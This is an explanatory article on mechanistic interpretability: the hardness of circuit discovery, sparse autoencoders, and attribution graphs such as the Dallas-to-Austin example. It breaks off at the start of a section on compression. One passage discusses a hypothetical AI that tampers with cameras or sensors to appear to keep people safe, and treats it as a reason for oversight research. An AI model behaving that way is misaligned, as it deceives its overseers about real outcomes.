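# Accepting long explanations of neural networks because they can be found

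## Why the shortest explanation is rarely the one found

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and the method the network ends up using is stored in those numbers without labels. An explanation in this field is an account of which parts do what.

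Researchers want explanations of neural networks to be short because people have to read them. They also want computers to produce them, because a large network has too many parts for anyone to go through one at a time. But for many questions about a network, no known practical method is guaranteed to find the shortest correct explanation, while several existing methods produce much longer ones. For example, sparse autoencoders can describe a model with millions of features, and attribution graphs trace a single output through hundreds or thousands of nodes.

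Researchers disagree about whether to accept longer explanations in exchange for being able to find them. Some accept the length and hope to organise it later. Others hold that a long list is not yet an explanation. A third group sees the length as a symptom of having picked the wrong parts, and a fourth would rather ask whether a tool does its job than how long its output is. All of them have to deal with the fact that finding a short explanation can be computationally much harder than finding a long one.

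### Activations, circuits and faithfulness

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer is made of units called neurons, which combine the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. The simplest kind of network, the multi-layer perceptron, consists only of such layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's activations by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons along with other components.

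A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour. To test this, they leave the circuit running and replace the activations of everything outside it with zeros, average values, or the network's activations on another input. They call this patching. If the output stays the same, the circuit is faithful.

A claim that a circuit is faithful must specify the inputs on which the circuit matches the model and how much error is allowed. Even a circuit that matches the model on a thousand test images may fail on a slightly altered image that looks identical to one of them.

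The whole network is a circuit that is perfectly faithful on every input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call this case trivial in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. It explains nothing, so researchers also require the circuit to be small.

### Four things that "length" can mean

"Small" and "long" blur four quantities, and arguments about interpretability often slide from one to another.

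Catalogue size is the number of distinct parts available to an explanation, and parts in use is the number that appear in the explanation of one particular input. A sparse autoencoder has an enormous catalogue, but only a few entries are active at once, just as a sentence uses only a few of the words in a dictionary. Showing that the catalogue is large therefore does not show that any single explanation is long.

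The work that a person or a program must do to read an explanation and confirm that it is right need not depend on the explanation's size. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example, though it concerns the inputs of a system and not its internal parts. Simas asked when somebody can drop an input from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions, and proved that confirming even one such deletion is coNP-complete when the system is given as a compact circuit. The checker has to rule out a counterexample among a vast number of cases, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

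One system Simas examined is a classifier of handwritten digits that reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out images, but it takes fifteen over all 4¹⁶ combinations of values, about 4.3 billion. Simas could check all the combinations because this classifier is a decision tree, whose branches divide the space of inputs into boxes with one prediction each, so only the boxes had to be compared. Without that known structure, the check could have been infeasible.

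Spare parts can make checking far more expensive than their number suggests. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, asked how many labelled examples somebody needs in order to be certain that a learned network computes exactly the intended function. They studied threshold circuits, whose units switch on when a weighted sum passes a set level. At a depth of two layers or more, a single extra unit can make the required number of examples grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They proved a similar result for transformers. Both results concern certainty from examples alone, and a checker who can also look inside the network may do better. (Some researchers put a number on checking cost by writing out a formal proof and measuring its length.)

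The remaining factor is the computation needed to find the explanation. It makes long explanations attractive, and it is the subject of the theorems that follow.

### Why finding a small circuit is hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham restated the informal questions of interpretability as exact computational problems about multi-layer perceptrons. Their basic problem is to take a network, one input and a number u, and either find a circuit of at most u neurons that has the same output as the network on that input or report that no such circuit exists. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems, in areas such as scheduling, packing and routing, for which decades of effort have produced none. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the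 problem.

The proof turns the clique problem, which is NP-hard, into a network. The problem is to decide whether, in a group where some people know each other, there are k people who all know one another. The network has four layers, in this order: one input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. A pair neuron switches on only if both of its person neurons are on. The output neuron switches on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on, which is the number of pairs among k people.

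Suppose k is three, so the output needs three pair neurons. A circuit of eight neurons has room for the input, the output, three pair neurons and three person neurons. It can keep the output on only if all three pairs are among the same three people, which requires the group to contain three people who all know each other. A fast general method for finding small circuits would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly.

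This network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow does not help. Adolfi and colleagues also asked whether a method's running time could be made to grow explosively only with some quantity that stays small in practice. They tried depth, the largest weight, the number of input and output neurons, and the size of the requested circuit, among others. If a standard conjecture of complexity theory is true, none of these quantities works.

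Everything so far concerns a circuit that matches the network on a single input. Finding one that matches on every possible input moves the problem up to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe is harder still, because even a lucky guess at the circuit must be checked against all inputs. A programmer can translate the single-input problem into a satisfiability problem, a puzzle about true and false values, which existing solvers may be able to solve. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the all-inputs problem cannot be translated this way.

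Settling for a nearly smallest circuit does not avoid the difficulty either. Standard conjectures, if true, also rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, methods that come as close as one likes in proportion if given more time, and three kinds of method that may occasionally err or run slowly. Several related problems are equally hard, such as finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

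The old question of which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another is easy to answer. A computer runs the network on both sets and compares the responses. Choosing a small set of parts that work together takes much more computation than listing what individual parts respond to.

### What a computer can find quickly

Adolfi and colleagues identified one kind of circuit that a fast search can always find, the quasi-minimal circuit. It is faithful on the given input and contains at least one part whose removal makes it unfaithful. The search shows which part this is, but the other parts may be unnecessary.

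The search is fast because it can repeatedly halve the number of neurons it has to consider. If the neurons are deleted one by one, in any order, the circuit matches the network at the start but not once every neuron is gone. At some step, then, a faithful circuit must become unfaithful, and the neuron deleted at that step is the breaking point. To find such a step, the search tests the circuit halfway through the order. If that circuit is faithful, the search continues in the second half, otherwise in the first. Each test halves the stretch that remains, so a network of a million neurons needs about twenty tests. The argument uses no knowledge of what the network does inside, which makes it general but also makes its guarantee weak.

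Adolfi and colleagues think this explains much of the field's practical experience. For example, the automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 removes one component at a time whenever the effect on behaviour is small. It runs in reasonable time, so it is unlikely to be solving an NP-hard problem. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look like minimal ones even when many of their parts do nothing.

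Between "one part is essential" and "no shorter circuit exists" there is a good deal of room. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide it into four grades of minimality and separate them with a toy network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

- v₁ copies x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

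XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal inputs cancel. The network outputs the XOR of all six nodes. Nodes v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, and v₆ adds nothing. That leaves v₁, so the whole network computes x₂. A deleted node counts as 0, and a circuit is faithful if it gives x₂ for all four combinations of inputs.

| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example | Faithfulness tests for n parts |
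|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one part breaks it | All six nodes | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ | n, if adding parts never breaks faithfulness |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ | No fast general method known |

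The full network is quasi-minimal because deleting v₁ reduces the output to 0, but it meets no stricter standard because deleting v₆ changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but that circuit also passes the stricter local test, since deleting any one of the five changes the output.

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows the weakness of the local test. Deleting any single node breaks it, but v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so both can be deleted together and v₁ alone still gives x₂. The pair v₂, v₄ has no removable nodes, because together they give x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂, which is x₂, and neither node gives x₂ alone. Yet this pair is larger than the one-node circuit v₁ and shares no node with it, so two people could each present a circuit with nothing superfluous and have no nodes in common.

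The binary search is short enough to do by hand. Take the deletion order v₆, v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅.

1. Delete the first three. The circuit v₃, v₄, v₅ gives x₁, which is wrong, so look earlier in the row.
2. Delete only v₆. The circuit v₁ to v₅ gives x₂, which is right, so look later.
3. Delete v₆ and v₁. The circuit v₂ to v₅ gives 0, which is wrong.

The search stops after three tests and returns the circuit v₁ to v₅, with v₁ as the breaking point. The order v₁ to v₆ gives a worse result. Deleting v₁, v₂ and v₃ leaves the output at 0, as does deleting v₁ alone, so the search returns the entire six-node network, which is quasi-minimal, as promised.

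A more thorough search tries every remaining part in turn, removes whichever it can, and repeats until a full round removes nothing. This guarantees a locally minimal circuit but can take up to about n² tests. With a thousand parts, it could need 500,500 tests, compared with ten for the binary search. On the toy network it needs eleven. It removes v₆ in the first round and nothing in the second, leaving five nodes. The order in which it tries the nodes makes no difference, because v₆ is the only one that can be removed on its own. A search that starts from the full network and removes one node at a time can never reach the shortest circuit, which has one node.

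Which grade of minimality a circuit meets also depends on how finely the network is divided. Merging v₂ and v₃ into one part means the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is no longer locally minimal, because the merged part can be removed. When they are separate, the test for local minimality doesn't detect that they can be removed together. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that, in general, a circuit that is not minimal can become minimal when it is described in finer detail, although one would expect finer detail to expose more waste.

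The patient search fails in the toy network because adding a part can break a faithful circuit. The node v₁ is faithful by itself but not together with v₂. Hadad and colleagues proved that where this never happens, a single pass through the parts, with n tests, is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. They also described a kind of faithfulness that guarantees this property. The circuit must match the model over a whole region of inputs, and must still match when the parts outside it take any values from a region at least as large. The proof also needs a technical condition on how activations combine. A stricter test of faithfulness can therefore simplify the search for a short circuit, though each test becomes harder to carry out.

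### What a guarantee costs in trained networks

Hadad, Katz and Bassan measured this on four small trained networks. Three classify images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and German traffic signs, respectively, and the fourth guides a taxiing aircraft using pictures of the runway. The parts were neurons in the digit network and filters (small pattern detectors) in the others. The number of filters ranged from eight in the aircraft network to 72 in the object classifier.

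The single-pass search had two versions. The first tested faithfulness on three sample images. The second used a verifier for each test, a program that can prove a bound on the output for every image within a small distance of the samples. Afterwards, the verifier checked how many circuits from the first version were also faithful over that whole region.

| Network | Size, tested on samples | Share that held over the region | Size, verified | Time, verified |
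|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search on samples took at most a third of a second. The verified search took thousands of times as long and found circuits that were 2 to 26 per cent longer, but all of them held over the region. In the aircraft network, the circuits that provably held had on average one more filter than those from the search on samples, most of which failed just outside the sample. A researcher who pruned for brevity on sample images alone would have removed filters that the circuits needed to hold over the region.

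Explanations get longer as the range of inputs they must cover widens. When Hadad and colleagues widened the region tenfold for the digit network, the verified circuit grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, most of the network. In the aircraft network, a similar widening increased the circuit from 6.1 filters to 7.9 out of eight. For these networks, a circuit that holds over a wide enough range is close to the trivial one, which is the whole network.

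However, a guarantee does not always make a circuit longer. In the digit network, circuits verified over a range of patched values, instead of a range of inputs, had 17.0 neurons on average. The cruder method of patching with zeros produced less reliable circuits that averaged 20.0 neurons.

They also tried to find the shortest circuit itself, using what they call blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. No faithful circuit can therefore be shorter than the smallest collection that includes a part from every known blocking set. If the list of blocking sets is complete, and adding parts never breaks faithfulness, that collection is the shortest faithful circuit.

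On the digit network, with one image at a time and blocking sets of at most three neurons, the blocking-set method was the slowest, taking thousands of verifier calls per image. Binary search was the fastest but found the largest circuits, while the single-pass search was slower and found smaller ones. In some runs, the single-pass circuit matched the lower bound on size. So in a network of a few dozen neurons, an ordinary search sometimes finds the shortest explanation, and the slower blocking-set method can prove that it is the shortest.

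### How far the argument reaches

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that no fast method works on every network, including networks built from acquaintance puzzles. Training may never produce networks that difficult. People solve large NP-hard problems every day because the instances that come up in practice often have structure that a solver can exploit. The blocking-set method itself relies on a solver for one such problem.

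Adolfi and colleagues know this, but they defend the worst-case approach because nobody can yet say what is typical of the networks that interpretability researchers face. They therefore think it sensible to start by asking which problems can be solved without extra assumptions. They accept that trained networks might have a benign structure. For example, if a network contains many circuits for the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, though the researcher must then choose between rival explanations. But they think the evidence so far is against benign structure, because existing methods often return circuits that disagree with one another or fail further tests.

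That evidence is weaker than they suggest. We would expect current search methods to give poor results if the problem were hard in practice, but also if the methods were merely crude. The experiments on small image networks show that a better test of faithfulness can lead to a much better explanation of almost the same length.

The theorems also cover only multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results bear on any neuron-by-neuron search through a transformer. A search among larger units, or among sparse autoencoder features, would need its own proof of difficulty. It is probably hard too, since it still involves choosing a few parts out of many that interact.

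Direct evidence from transformers is mixed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Claudia Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits on several criteria, including minimality. Circuits deliberately built into a model came close to the ideal, while those discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that find formulas to fit data, is more encouraging, because a further pruning step after the main search rarely found a smaller circuit. However, the study's minimality test removes one component at a time, and v₂ and v₃ in the toy network would pass such a test.

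Verification cannot yet show whether an explanation of a large model is the shortest one. Hadad and colleagues report that verifiers can now handle moderately large image networks but that transformers remain a major challenge. In an afternoon, a researcher can find a faithful circuit of five hundred parts in a current language model, but no practical method can determine whether fifty would have been enough.

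## The case for accepting length: decompose everything first

Researchers with a faithful circuit of five hundred parts can study it even if they cannot find out whether fifty would have been enough. Several of the largest interpretability projects try to break a whole model into parts that people can understand, however many that takes, and leave the search for a simpler account until later.

Supporters of this strategy expect a long list because a network may represent far more concepts than it has neurons. If so, a short list would leave some out. They also point out that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce an error, can produce the long list automatically. A computer can then search the list, suggest labels for its entries and pick out the few that affect a particular output.

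### More concepts than neurons

The obvious way to decompose a layer is to list its neurons, which requires no search. But neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little by examining a model neuron by neuron.

One proposed cause is superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. A layer's dimensions are the separate numbers in its activations. In the simplest models of superposition, each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations, and the activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A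 space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up a little of others.

The overlap does little harm if most features are absent most of the time. Suppose a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two features that are never negative. A readout can estimate f₁ as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise, and estimate f₂ from −h in the same way. This works unless both features are present at once. If each is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the other, both are present in one out of ten thousand. Shi and colleagues report that as the features become rarer, a readout with this cut-off at zero recovers almost all the variation in both, while a purely linear readout misses at least half the variation in each.

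The number of dimensions a layer needs therefore depends mainly on how many features are present at once. A single linear map that recovers every combination needs nearly the square of that number of dimensions. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features can work with a multiple of the number itself, up to a logarithmic factor. In principle, a layer with a few thousand dimensions could carry millions of features if only a few dozen were present on any one input.

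None of this proves that trained language models use superposition, which is still a disputed hypothesis. Neurons would also be polysemantic if features had perpendicular directions that didn't line up with single neurons, and then a complete catalogue of features need not be longer than the list of neurons. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, a complete catalogue has to be long whatever method produces it.

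### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

If features are directions and few are present at a time, a researcher can look for them by sparse coding, which means finding a dictionary of directions such that every activation vector is close to a sum of a few entries. B. K. Natarajan proved in 1995 that finding the fewest entries that rebuild a given vector within a set error is NP-hard, even when the dictionary is known. Here the dictionary is also unknown, and there may be billions of vectors.

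A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns an approximate solution. Its dictionary entries are called latents, or features when researchers take them to stand for concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The training works like this:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer for every token (a word or word fragment).
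2. Encode x by computing a strength for each latent, fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ). The vector eᵢ determines what the latent responds to, and bᵢ shifts its threshold.
3. Decode by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, multiplied by their strengths, and a constant: x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
4. Compute the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.
5. Adjust all the eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeat.

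The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Including the length of dᵢ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to compensate.

A small example shows why the penalty leads to fewer active latents. Suppose the activations are (3, 3), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the unit-length diagonal, about (0.71, 0.71). The first two together rebuild the activations with strengths of 3 each, a total of 6. The diagonal alone rebuilds them with a strength of about 4.24, so the penalty is lower for one latent than for two.

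Some SAEs instead use a top-k rule, which keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. The researcher then chooses the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty.

Training is feasible because the encoder does one round of multiplication and addition per token instead of searching for the best combination of latents. Gradient descent gradually improves the encoder's weights, and nobody has to label any text. However, this method doesn't guarantee the fewest latents for any vector or the best dictionary overall. The fast search for quasi-minimal circuits similarly gains speed by not guaranteeing the smallest circuit, though it does guarantee that the circuit has at least one essential part.

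The results also improve predictably. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, provided they split the compute well between more latents and more training. They could therefore estimate how much a larger dictionary would improve the results before training it.

### From thousands of latents to tens of millions

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023 in Anthropic's online research series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer and split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A major worry at the time was that the method might need too much compute for the models people use.

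Templeton and colleagues addressed that worry seven months later with three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | About 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 11.7 million |

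The widest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of the dead latents may respond to things that appear less than once in ten million tokens, though the team expected better training to reduce their number.

In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the widest SAE, that is less than one latent in 100,000.

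Many latents were easy to recognise. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. To check four such latents, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand pieces of text for each on how well they fitted the proposed label. Text that activated a latent strongly nearly always fitted. The team had picked these four because they were straightforward, so the result does not show how accurate a typical label is, but the method shows how a computer can check a list too long for people to read.

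The team did not think the inventory was complete, and had no rigorous way to test whether the features captured the model's actual computations. OpenAI reached a similar position with GPT-4. In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a top-k autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI said that mapping all the concepts in a leading model might require billions or even trillions of latents.

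Outside researchers now have large dictionaries too. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers open models with up to 27 billion parameters. A wider dictionary may capture more of a model, or it may break the same concepts into smaller pieces.

### From a list to a graph

To explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers need to know how the latents affect one another, not just which latents there are.

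A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each token. An SAE describes the activations at one point in this sequence. A transcoder uses a similar sparse dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, so each latent stands for a small step in the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used these latents to trace computations backwards, finding what activated one latent, then what activated that, and so on.

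*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents takes input at one layer and helps predict the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. This shortens the explanation, because models often strengthen the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in the first layer. However, if the original model does build up the signal in steps, the shorter graph hides this.

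The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had an average of 88 latents active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 active latents and an error of about 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million latents for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,844 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, or about three weeks on eight.

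Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model that researchers can run like the original. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of test cases. The test was fairly demanding, since it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Small errors at early layers also grow as they pass through later ones.

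To study one prompt, the team therefore corrects the replacement model by adding error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The team also freezes the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and certain scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the transcoder is right, because the error nodes supply whatever it missed.

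With these values frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another is the first latent's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. A latent with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the later latent's input. If the only other contribution is −1, the total input is 1. A computer can therefore explain why a latent is active by listing the terms of this sum.

An attribution graph represents all these contributions for one prompt as edges between nodes. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a backward trace stops when it reaches one.

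The full graph is far too large to read. At 235 active latents per token, a ten-token prompt gives about 2,350 latent nodes and can give millions of edges. The team prunes the graph with an algorithm that first makes all edge weights positive and scales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along each path from a node to the output and adds up the results to get the node's influence. If A is the table of scaled weights, one matrix calculation covers paths of every length: A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80 per cent of the total influence, and prunes the edges more lightly.

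Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. For one short prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how the result of pruning depends on the share of influence kept. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

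| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This is fast because the algorithm ranks nodes by their individual influence. Finding the smallest set of nodes that would together produce the output is the kind of problem that Adolfi and colleagues proved NP-hard for MLP neurons. The algorithm does not attempt this, so a pruned graph is not guaranteed to be close to the shortest.

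Finally, researchers group latents with similar roles into supernodes, mostly by hand. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them, lists support for open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text.

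### One graph, from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

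The team computed the graph, looked at texts that activated each important latent, and grouped the latents into supernodes with labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas group activated the Texas group, and the capital group activated "say a capital". Both routes led to "say Austin". Direct edges also ran from Dallas to Austin, which suggested a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

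This account describes the replacement model. To test it on the original model, the team suppressed one group at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing Dallas weakened the Texas latents but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not Texas. When the team suppressed "say a capital", the model's completions were not capitals.

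In the most convincing test, the model answered "Sacramento" after the team suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic. The intervention holds the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, so direct effects within that range have to match the graph. The final answer isn't constrained this way, so the change to Sacramento is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. The team also chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

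A researcher could easily have guessed that Texas was involved and looked for it directly. Lindsey and colleagues see more value in cases where the guess would have been wrong. When they studied how the model wrote a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", they expected it to choose the rhyme at the end of the second line. Instead, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. In 25 other poems, activating the latents for a chosen word at that point made the next line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

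This supports making the inventory before forming a hypothesis. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property in the activations, takes much less compute to train than a dictionary of 30 million latents, but someone has to decide what to look for before training it. Lindsey and colleagues expect that choosing the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part, especially as models develop more complex behaviour.

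### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to determine. Their published examples are successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One common reason the graphs fail is that they take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that responds to text following "(b)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention. The team had to investigate further by hand to find latents that seem to mark correct answers. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to include attention in the graphs.

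Gaps in the dictionary cause other failures. When the team gave the model a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The model refused the request, but the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

Even a graph without such gaps may describe a different mechanism from the one the original model uses. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the order matched perfectly. They also disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way. The two changed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers, so a short link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

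Reading a graph takes time as well. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and, when the method works, usually understands the overall picture after an hour or two. Anthropic estimates a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, and suggests that researchers may need AI assistance to study the thousands of words that models write when they reason at length.

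Supporters reply that these are early tools. The dictionary has to be trained only once, after which every investigation takes less work, and both teams expect better methods to replace cross-layer transcoders. Supporters also think much of the length comes from the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues call massive complexity their most consistent finding, even in simple contexts, and conclude that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. Their evidence does not settle this, because they examined only graphs made of one kind of latent, and different parts might give a smaller graph.

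### Explanations that nobody has to read

An explanation can be much longer if no person has to read it. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), takes this view in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* He argues that finding any explanation at all is a more modest goal than finding one that is small or that people can understand.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts a smiling face will appear on a camera. It might predict this because it represents a person standing in front of the camera, or because it represents someone tampering with the camera to make it show a picture of a face. He wants explanations specific enough to differ between these cases. A program could then check whether a new prediction has the same explanation as earlier, trusted ones, without a person needing to follow the details.

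Without a limit on size, researchers could offer the whole network as its own explanation. Christiano hopes to replace the limit with a formal definition of what counts as an explanation and a program that can verify explanations. The rest of his argument depends on that definition, which ARC did not yet have when he wrote.

With a definition and a verifier, we could search for explanations and clearly measure success. Christiano starts by hoping that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, which would allow 175 billion for GPT-3. Nobody could read that many, but gradient descent has already found a model of that size. A second search could run alongside training, adjusting the explanation slightly after each small change to the model.

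The simple version of this hope fails, as Christiano shows with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining some regularity in the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation can therefore be longer than the system it explains.

Finding the explanation may still take little computation. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can explain certain correlations between cells. They only matter in a large random grid if they often arise there by chance, so a search that spends as much computation on random patterns as the simulation does should also find them. Christiano conjectures that, in general, finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He had neither a strong argument that this holds in the worst case nor a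 clear counterexample.

The theorems about small circuits neither refute nor support the conjecture. They depend on a limit on the number of parts, and explanations of unlimited length could still be hard to find for some other reason.

Christiano thinks this failure would teach researchers something important. Suppose an AI system chooses actions by predicting their consequences, and its developers need a classifier to separate actions that keep people safe from those that only make the sensors show that people are safe. If no efficient method can find such a classifier, training would fail even with perfect labels for every example. The developers would then be unable to teach the system the distinction they care about, which is a deeper problem than being unable to read the network.

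He suspects that finding explanations and finding such classifiers are closely related, so a proof that one is feasible would probably suggest that the other is too. If researchers failed to find explanations, they would have specific hard cases to examine and a reason to be cautious about other safety methods that need to make the same distinction. The failure would not prove that the classifiers can't be found.

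ARC has since made progress on simpler systems. It describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multi-layer perceptron from its weights more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. The algorithm's accuracy guarantee is an average over networks with random weights, so it does not cover any particular trained network. In 2026 Christiano returned to lead ARC. He gave less than even odds that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it.

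## The case for compression: a long list is not yet understanding

Christiano would accept an explanation of any length, provided that someone can define what an explanation is. Other researchers think brevity should be part of the definition. In their view, explaining something means finding a regularity that lets people describe it more briefly, and a list of every detail doesn't identify one.

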